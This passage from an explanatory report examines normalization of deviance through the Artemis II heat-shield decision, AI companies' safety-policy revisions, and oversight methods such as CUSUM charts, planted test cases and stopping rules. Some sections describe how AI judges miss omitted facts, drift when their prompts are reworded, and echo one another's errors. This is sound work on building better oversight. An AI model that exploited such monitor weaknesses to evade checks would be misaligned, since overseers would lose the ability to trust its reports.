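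NASA decided to keep the heat shield already on the Artemis II capsule and change the route home instead. The new route left out the skip and, by Marín's figures, cut the time at high temperature from 20 minutes to 13. It also gave the capsule less range to avoid bad weather at the landing site (Fortune, 2026). Reid Wiseman, who would command the mission, said the shield would be safe on the new path. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut, told KQ2 that some doubt lingers before any flight but that NASA "really does understand what they have."

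Camarda thought NASA understood much less. NASA invited him to a meeting on 8 January 2026, and he writes that it opened with the administrator, Jared Isaacman, declaring the decision final. Camarda had one day to read the technical documents. His main objection was to the Crack Indicator Tool, a simple model that engineers had calibrated on flat samples four to six inches across. The tool estimated whether a crack would start, but it could not predict how far the crack would grow or whether a chunk would break off a curved shield 16.5 feet wide. Camarda compared it to Crater, the equation that engineers applied far beyond the range of its test data during Columbia's last flight.

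He also predicted that changing the route "would do little" to stop the damage, because a chart in one of NASA's internal reports showed that about 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces had come off Artemis I during the first burst of heating. The new shield was less permeable than the old one, so he expected it to be more likely to break up.

Parts of Camarda's account resemble the shuttle's history. He found a picture of a 2019 test in which Avcoat had already cracked and shed material. When he raised it at the meeting, the NASA official Amit Kshatriya replied, "Hindsight is 20/20." According to The Space Review, Kshatriya had said elsewhere that "a lot of little links in the error chain" had left NASA unable to predict the damage from ground tests. Camarda reports that the program did not want the delay that replacing the shield would cause, and Scientific American quoted a similar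 remark about the schedule. Before the flight, The Space Review published an essay titled *Normalization of deviance*, illustrated with the damaged shield. Camarda called the plan "playing Russian roulette", so people can make that comparison in advance, even if the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought otherwise.

Unlike with the O-rings or the foam, NASA also spent two years looking for the cause, postponed the crewed flight, and ordered more permeable blocks for later missions. Some of its language was less careful, though. It wrote that the shield's thermal performance on Artemis I had "exceeded expectations" and that a crew would have been safe, which is close to the argument Feynman rejected about O-rings that had burned only a third of the way through.

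### What the flight showed

Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. Soon afterward, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost much less char than on Artemis I, in line with the ground tests. In October, NASA (2026) confirmed in a fuller statement that the shield had performed as expected. The shield lost char in nine spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026).

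This is strong evidence against Camarda's prediction. If the new route had prevented only the losses that came after the first burst of heating, roughly 40 to 45 of the 103 spots should have appeared again. That estimate treats spots and pieces as the same thing, which they may not be. Instead, the damage fell about tenfold, although by Camarda's own account the shield's material was worse. NASA had said beforehand which change would reduce the damage and why.

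The safe return itself proves much less. Suppose one side had put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 20 and the other at 1 in 1,000. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should then have favored the lower one by only about 51 to 49. By the formula for runs without a failure, a single success rules out only risks above 95 percent. Artemis I had also returned intact, and nobody thought that settled the argument.

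The flight also didn't refute Camarda's criticism of the Crack Indicator Tool. NASA correctly predicted that the damage would decrease, but that doesn't show its engineers could have said how large a piece might break off or how close the shield was to a dangerous loss. Engineers began cutting samples and taking X-ray scans in August, and EconoTimes reported in October that tests and thermal analysis were continuing. The results could provide better evidence of the safety margin than the landing did.

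If the shield had failed, investigators would have found Camarda's paper, the picture from 2019 and Kshatriya's remark, and Artemis II would now be a standard example of normalization of deviance. The same evidence exists after the successful flight, and anyone who dismisses it now but would have found it damning after a disaster has to explain why the outcome changes its significance.

### Whether revisions follow evidence or competition

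Barkett and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require an accident. AI companies publish and periodically revise their safety policies. A researcher could collect the revisions, record whether each one made the policy stricter or looser, and compare their dates with those of safety incidents and of competitive events such as a rival's release. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its limits should become stronger or more exact. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let the company respond to competitors should become entrenched. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

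The test is useful because outsiders can run it on public documents and either result is possible. But Barkett and colleagues call it only a partial way to separate the two explanations, and concede that the full evidence for normalization exists only after a failure.

Timing is the most obvious difficulty. If important rival releases arrive at random, about once a month, then 63 percent of revisions will come within 30 days after one by chance. A company that had revised its policy six times would have about a 6 percent chance of seeing all six follow a release that closely, even if it had paid no attention to its rivals. New safety findings also appear constantly, so a company can nearly always point to one to justify a change. Researchers would need many revisions from several companies, or internal records of the reasons for each change.

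Whether a change loosens or tightens a rule isn't a reliable guide either. Learning sometimes shows that a rule was too strict, and a company that never relaxed any rule would be ignoring part of its evidence. A company may also loosen a rule openly because its rivals have no such rule. Judged by direction alone, this would look like normalization, but it is closer to a deliberate gamble.

NASA's history suggests a more serious problem, which is that the test could miss harmful drift. The written requirement that the tank should shed no debris stayed in force while practice moved away from it, so a study of the requirement alone would have found no drift. The label "in-family" began as a safety reform after Challenger, and the test would have counted it as learning, but it later helped managers to close foam anomalies. NASA also treated each safe return as new safety information, so a researcher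 who checked only whether its decisions followed such information would have found that they did.

The test would work better if researchers also considered what the new information was about. Evidence about why damage happens and what limits it can justify a looser standard. The fact that the last damage did no harm is much weaker support. For the O-rings and the foam, NASA relied heavily on earlier harmless outcomes and often misunderstood the evidence about causes and limits. For Artemis II, it had some of both kinds of evidence. The finding that permeable Avcoat did not crack was about the cause of the damage, while the claim that a crew would have survived Artemis I was only about the outcome.

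Schedule pressure may still have influenced the choice to keep the shield already on the capsule, since a decision can respond to both new evidence and a deadline. NASA's actions after the successful flight are easier to classify. It is going ahead with a more permeable shield for Artemis III, whereas it kept the foam ramps on the shuttle's tank after every foam loss until the Columbia accident.

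## Methods for detecting weakening assurance in time

An overseer can detect weakening assurance without first deciding whether the cause is learning, competition or normalization. She needs a measurement taken the same way every time and a standard that doesn't change.

A hypothetical firm sends its regulator a safety report every month. A clerk at the regulator samples claims from each report and tries to check them against the firm's raw records. At first he can check 90 percent of them. Then the share falls by one percentage point a month, too slowly for anyone to remark on it.

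### Why a moving baseline misses a steady decline

Suppose the regulator compares each month with the average of the previous six and accepts a shortfall of up to 5 points. To see what happens, let quality fall by d in each period and compare it with the mean of the previous n periods. Quality was d higher one period ago, 2d higher two periods ago, and nd higher n periods ago. The gap between the mean and the present value is the average of these differences:

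gap = (d + 2d + … + nd) / n = d(n + 1) / 2

The gap does not depend on the starting level or the time elapsed, so it is the same after three years as after six months. The firm's gap stays at 3.5 points, below the regulator's tolerance of 5. In month 36 the clerk can check only 54 percent of the claims, but the average for the previous six months is 57.5 percent, so the report passes.

A longer window helps somewhat because it can detect slower declines. With a window of n periods, the gap exceeds a tolerance T only if quality falls faster than 2T/(n + 1) per period. For a tolerance of five points, that is 1.43 points a month with a six-month window and 0.77 with a twelve-month one. Any slower decline can continue indefinitely without exceeding the tolerance.

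Some widely used methods for spotting disease outbreaks have this weakness. The simplest version of the Early Aberration Reporting System, called C1 in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks*, compares today's cases with the mean of the previous seven days. It raises an alarm when today's count is more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely numbers scatter) above that mean. A second version, C2, leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and today.

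If cases rise by the same number every day, today's count is four daily steps above the C1 baseline and six above the C2 baseline. But the rise also makes the counts on the seven baseline days vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 steps. Today's count is therefore only 1.9 standard deviations high under C1 and 2.8 under C2, however steep the rise. A third version, which adds up the excess over three days, would detect the rise. According to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, these methods are particularly useful when little past data is available. In that case, a moving baseline may be the only option.

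A moving baseline works well for catching sudden drops, provided someone looks at it. At five American airports, the share of security screeners who met their training requirements fell by 15 to 26 percentage points in 2018, from above the 90 percent target to well below it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, were unaware of the drop. They had the figures but were not monitoring them from year to year.

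### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of shortfalls from a fixed baseline. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The total starts at zero, and after each period t it becomes:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + shortfall − k)

Here k is a small shortfall that the overseer ignores in each period. She raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, h. The table shows this calculation for the firm, with a baseline of 90 percent, k = 1.5 and h = 12, on the assumption that the share was steady at 90 percent before the decline began.

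| Month | Share checkable (%) | Mean of previous six months | Gap from that mean | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 90.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88 | 89.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 87 | 89.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 86 | 89.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 85 | 88.3 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 84 | 87.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 (alarm) |
| 12 | 78 | 81.5 | 3.5 | 60.5 |
| 36 | 54 | 57.5 | 3.5 | 612.5 |

The chart triggers an alarm in month 6, when the clerk can still check 84 percent of the claims. It does so mostly because the baseline is fixed, since a simple rule that triggers when the share falls more than 5 points below 90 percent would also have triggered in month 6. The running total matters more when a decline is small but lasting. If the share dropped to 87 percent and stayed there, the simple rule would never trigger, but the chart would add 1.5 points a month to its total and pass its limit in month 9.

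Even a cumulative sum can miss a slow decline if its baseline moves. If the regulator measured each shortfall from the six-month average, the chart would detect the one-point decline three months later, but it would never detect a decline slower than about 0.43 points a month. With the fixed baseline, it detects a decline of 0.4 points a month in month 12.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, describe how two fields use the same formula with different baselines. In industrial quality control, the baseline is a target or an average from an initial period when the process ran well. In software that monitors machine-learning models for changed conditions, it is most often the average of all observations so far, including the latest. If quality declines from the first observation, that average falls half as fast as quality does, so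 the gap between them grows more slowly than it would with a fixed baseline.

Quality engineers usually set k at half the smallest lasting change they want to catch quickly, so a k of 1.5 suits a drop of 3 points. The total never goes below zero. *Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgeons, explains that without this floor, a long run of good results would build up credit that a later deterioration would have to use up before anyone noticed it. Part of Feynman's complaint about NASA was that officials treated past flights as this kind of credit.

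### Noise and false alarms

If the clerk samples 100 claims a month and the true share stays at 90 percent, chance alone gives his results a standard deviation of about 3 points. Assuming this scatter follows a bell curve, the running-total chart would raise a false alarm about once in 28 years, and the plain 5-point rule about once every 21 months. Both methods catch the firm's decline at about the same time, so the better argument for the running total is that it raises fewer false alarms.

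Noise would also make the six-month comparison raise an alarm in about one month in 16 when nothing was wrong, and in about one month in three during the decline. But the alarms would be no larger or more frequent in month 36 than in month 7, and most would disappear the following month, so a busy regulator could easily attribute them to chance.

The chart mainly takes up the clerk's time, and sampling fewer claims to save time quickly makes it less useful. With 50 claims a month instead of 100, false alarms come about every four years, and with 25 they come about every 18 months. Even at 100 claims a month per firm, a regulator watching 100 firms would have three or four false alarms a year to investigate.

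Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a monitor for models that predict patients' risks. At one setting, it detected 40 of 48 changes that the researchers had deliberately introduced, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. In a smaller set of runs, the highest setting produced no false alarms but took about four times as long as the lowest to detect a change. *KAISEN* recommends no default setting, and advises users to decide in advance how many false alarms they will accept and to calibrate the monitor on their own patients.

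Overseers cannot safely repeat an ordinary statistical test after every new case, because they will eventually find a result "significant at the 5 percent level" by chance. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) examined 371 heart transplants at a London hospital and found that such repeated testing had a 17 percent chance of a false alarm over the series.

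These charts are well suited to detecting slow decline, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends them for subtle, gradual changes in medical AI. Few developers seem to plan for any monitoring, however. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

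When the work changes, an overseer may have good reason to set a new baseline for a chart, and *KAISEN* advises recalibrating when the patient population changes. But if she does this after every alarm, she again has a moving baseline, which can hide a gradual decline. Plotting results against both the original and new baselines would at least show the total change.

### What a chart might have caught at Bristol and in Hyde

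In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a close relative of the CUSUM to two British medical scandals. One was the high death rate among babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The other was the murder of more than 200 patients by their family doctor, Harold Shipman.

Their method adds a score for each patient, which depends on how likely the patient was to die anyway. Suppose the expected chance of death is p, and the test asks whether the odds of death are R times what they should be. The scores, using natural logarithms, are:

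death: ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]
survival: ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

If R is 2, the death of a patient with a 10 percent risk adds 0.60 to the total, and the death of a patient with a 50 percent risk adds 0.29. If the patients survive, the total falls by 0.10 and 0.41 respectively. A surgeon who takes on difficult cases therefore does not look worse merely for having more deaths. When the total crosses an upper boundary, the test signals that the death rate is too high.

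Spiegelhalter and his colleagues found that, with reasonable boundaries, the test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after a national register of heart surgery came out in 1991. The operations they studied continued until 1995. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on which records they used and what they compared him with. When they applied the same test to a team of heart surgeons in London, they found nothing significantly wrong.

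According to *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004), the 65th of Shipman's 215 confirmed victims died in January 1986, just after the earlier alarm. At least 151 people might therefore have lived if someone had acted on that alarm at once. The later alarm, in 1997, would have come only a year before his arrest.

Spiegelhalter and Best stress that even the 1985 alarm was possible "only theoretically", because nobody had data on death rates among individual family doctors' patients. Deaths were still a good thing to count, because Shipman could falsify the cause on a death certificate but could not hide that the patient had died.

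A later feasibility study gives a better idea of how such monitoring would work on doctors whom nobody suspected. Researchers at Imperial College London charted patient deaths for 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999, and 12 doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm limit. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. At the same rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged nearly 300 innocent ones over the seven years. Spiegelhalter and Best thought this workable if an alarm led to careful, staged inquiries, but warned against treating an alarm as an accusation.

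These reconstructions have the same hindsight problem as the shuttle inquiries, since the researchers knew which doctor and which hospital to examine. They show that the counts contained a signal well before the end, but not how quickly anyone would have believed it.

### Planting cases with known answers

The regulator's chart depends on the clerk's judgment, so if he gradually becomes more willing to call a claim checkable, the chart stays flat while the reports get worse. The regulator can test him by adding a few claims that she knows have no records behind them and counting how many he passes. Because she already knows the right answers, she can measure his errors without relying on his judgment or on how often real problems occur.

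Airports use planted cases in X-ray screening. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to notice it and call for a search. The mammogram experiments suggest that planted cases may also keep people alert by making targets less rare.

Covert tests examine a whole checkpoint. In 2015 auditors from the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry forbidden items through security at eight airports. The department's inspector general told Congress in *TSA* (Roth, 2015) that the auditors had no special knowledge or training and that results were consistent across every airport. He blamed equipment, procedures and human error. The figures are classified, but The Washington Times (2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests.

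If that figure is right, 70 tests were enough to show that the detection rate was intolerably low, because treating them as a random sample puts the true rate between about 1 and 12 percent. Noticing a drop from 95 percent to 90 would take far more tests. Repeating a test years later can also reveal a lack of progress. Roth reported, for example, that checked-baggage screening had not improved between 2009 and 2014, although the government had spent more than $550 million on it.

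Planted tests take up testers' time and slow down real work, and someone has to make sure that a planted falsehood never ends up in the real record. They can also decay in several ways, and the TSA managed most of them. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), some airports failed to submit their image-projection results in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA did not analyze the results it had for national trends. It also did not track whether airports acted on recommendations from covert tests. (The agency later fixed the reporting, and GAO closed that recommendation.)

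Tests also become less useful when the people being tested can recognize them. HSToday reported that GAO, after reviewing the covert tests again, recommended that the TSA look at what might affect "the covertness and consistency" of tests run by airport officials. The choice of tests can also become outdated. GAO found that the office responsible for those tests chose its scenarios largely by professional judgment, without using the TSA's own assessment of which threats were most likely.

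A test can detect failures without leading to changes. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth told another committee that the 2015 results had not surprised the TSA, whose internal tests had shown similar failures. The Secretary of Homeland Security ordered new training and revised procedures only after the inspector general's findings.

Researchers have used the same idea to test AI systems that grade other AI systems. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes removing a fact from a medical note to test AI judges. Across eight designs, the judges could tell the altered note from the complete one little better than chance, although they were good at noticing added or changed facts. An overseer who planted only false additions would have concluded that the judges worked well.

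The judge can also drift while the notes stay the same. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 percent to 79.0 percent. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise teams to fix the judge's full configuration before testing and to have it re-score a set of cases that clinicians have already labeled. Because those cases don't change, any shift in their scores comes from the judge.

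### Waivers that expire

A waiver with no end date lets a departure from a requirement continue until someone objects. If the waiver expires, the activity stops unless someone who wants to continue it justifies the departure again. Expiry therefore exposes departures that nobody can still justify, including those whose original sponsor has left.

Yearly expiry takes more work as the number of waivers grows. If an organization has 200 waivers and each renewal takes a specialist two days, renewals take 400 working days a year, or nearly two full-time specialists. This workload gives managers a reason to fix minor departures instead of renewing the waivers for them, but it also tempts managers to renew every waiver in one meeting.

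NASA's record with the boosters shows that an expiry date alone achieves little. Each of Mulloy's waivers of the launch constraint covered a single flight, about as short a term as a waiver can have, but he judged every renewal against a moving baseline.

A stronger rule would require each waiver renewal to state how far practice now departs from the original requirement and to cite new evidence, since the last approval, about the cause of the problem. Someone other than the person who signed the first waiver should decide whether to renew it. Consecutive renewals are also worth counting, since a waiver on its sixth renewal is in effect a change to the standard, and the organization should justify it as one.

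Expiry dates can't help with a departure that nobody recorded as one. When NASA closed foam losses as "in-family", it treated them as settled, so there was nothing to renew.

### Stopping rules written in advance

A stopping rule states beforehand which result will halt an activity, who will halt it and what would allow it to resume. If that result occurs and the work continues, the rule shows that people have departed from their own earlier judgment and when they did so. It can't reveal a problem that nobody is measuring.

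St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000 because of concern about deaths. Newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died. Poloniecki and colleagues, who counted only deaths within 30 days of surgery, found five in the last ten. They then applied seven statistical tests to the whole program. At the end, three of the seven indicated that deaths were above an assumed national average of 15 percent.

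Any of the seven tests would have been defensible, although their chances of a false alarm over the whole series ranged from 0.2 percent to 28 percent. But if people choose a test because recent results look bad, nobody can calculate how likely it is to mislead them. The same is true if they pick a reassuring test after seeing good results. Choosing the test before seeing the results avoids both problems.

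Thiokol's engineers proposed their 53°F limit only on the evening before a launch, although they had known since June 1985 how slowly a cold ring recovered. If NASA had adopted a temperature limit in the summer of 1985, that evening's teleconference would have started with a rule against launching, and Mulloy would have had to argue for an exception. He might have got one, but the engineers would not have had to prove that the joint would fail.

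A rule's default when evidence is missing matters as much as its threshold. Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing AI systems in stages, with each new stage requiring positive evidence of safety. They argue that a company that proceeds by default and stops only on proof of failure has repeated NASA's reversed burden of proof. They would also give the power to halt a release to people who don't have the power to ship it. Abou Mrad and colleagues want medical AI teams to set criteria in advance for withdrawing a new version, and to apply them even if an AI judge's scores are improving.

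Stopping rules cost money whenever they halt something harmless, and people write them when they know least about the system. A rule that stops work too often will lose support. One answer is to match the response to the strength of the signal, so that a first alarm delays the next expansion and only a second one stops the work.

A stopping rule usually weakens when someone revises it shortly before it would apply. While its models were still becoming more capable, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company can have honest reasons for such a change, so a ban on revisions would go too far. An overseer could instead require that a revision take effect only after the next scheduled decision, and that the company publish what the old rule would have required. People can also weaken a rule by keeping its wording but narrowing its definitions, as NASA did with its turbine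 blades.

### Repeating a sample of reports

The most direct way to check a report is to have someone else redo the work from the raw records. Doing this for every report would double the work, but a random sample is often enough. If 5 percent of a firm's reports are false, redoing 60 chosen at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false report. If only 1 percent are false, the chance is about 45 percent. These chances depend far more on the size of the sample than on the total number of reports, so as the total grows, a smaller share needs to be redone.

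The TSA hired an independent contractor to run covert tests similar to its own. GAO reported that the contractor's results indicated the TSA's figures had probably overstated screeners' performance. Without the contractor's tests, the TSA could have compared its figures with a fixed baseline for years without discovering the problem.

A second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms. An auditor who starts with a signed report is in a similar position.

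To be independent, a second reviewer must also be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. In one evaluation of a system that advises on children's care, AI judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with physicians. A second AI judge can therefore confirm the first one's mistakes, as can a second engineer trained by the first.

Some disagreement is normal, which makes the results harder to interpret. Three urologists who applied the same guidelines to the same consultations reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. An overseer can have two people independently repeat some of the same reports to learn how much they differ from each other before she blames the original author.

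High agreement between an auditor and the original reviewer can be just as misleading. Suppose the auditor repeats 100 reviews and finds five unsafe reports, all of which the reviewer had passed. The reviewer had also wrongly rejected five safe reports. The two agree on 90 of the 100 reports, although the reviewer caught none of the unsafe ones. The overseer needs to know how many of the unsafe reports the reviewer caught.

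Repetition becomes a weaker check when the firm chooses which reports to send, when it no longer keeps the raw records, or when auditors save time by repeating only the reports that someone has already questioned. Checking doubtful cases is useful, but it doesn't reveal errors in the cases that everybody accepted. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend drawing one random sample from the cases that raised no flag and another from those on which the AI judge and the clinicians agreed, because the judge and the clinicians may have made the same mistake.
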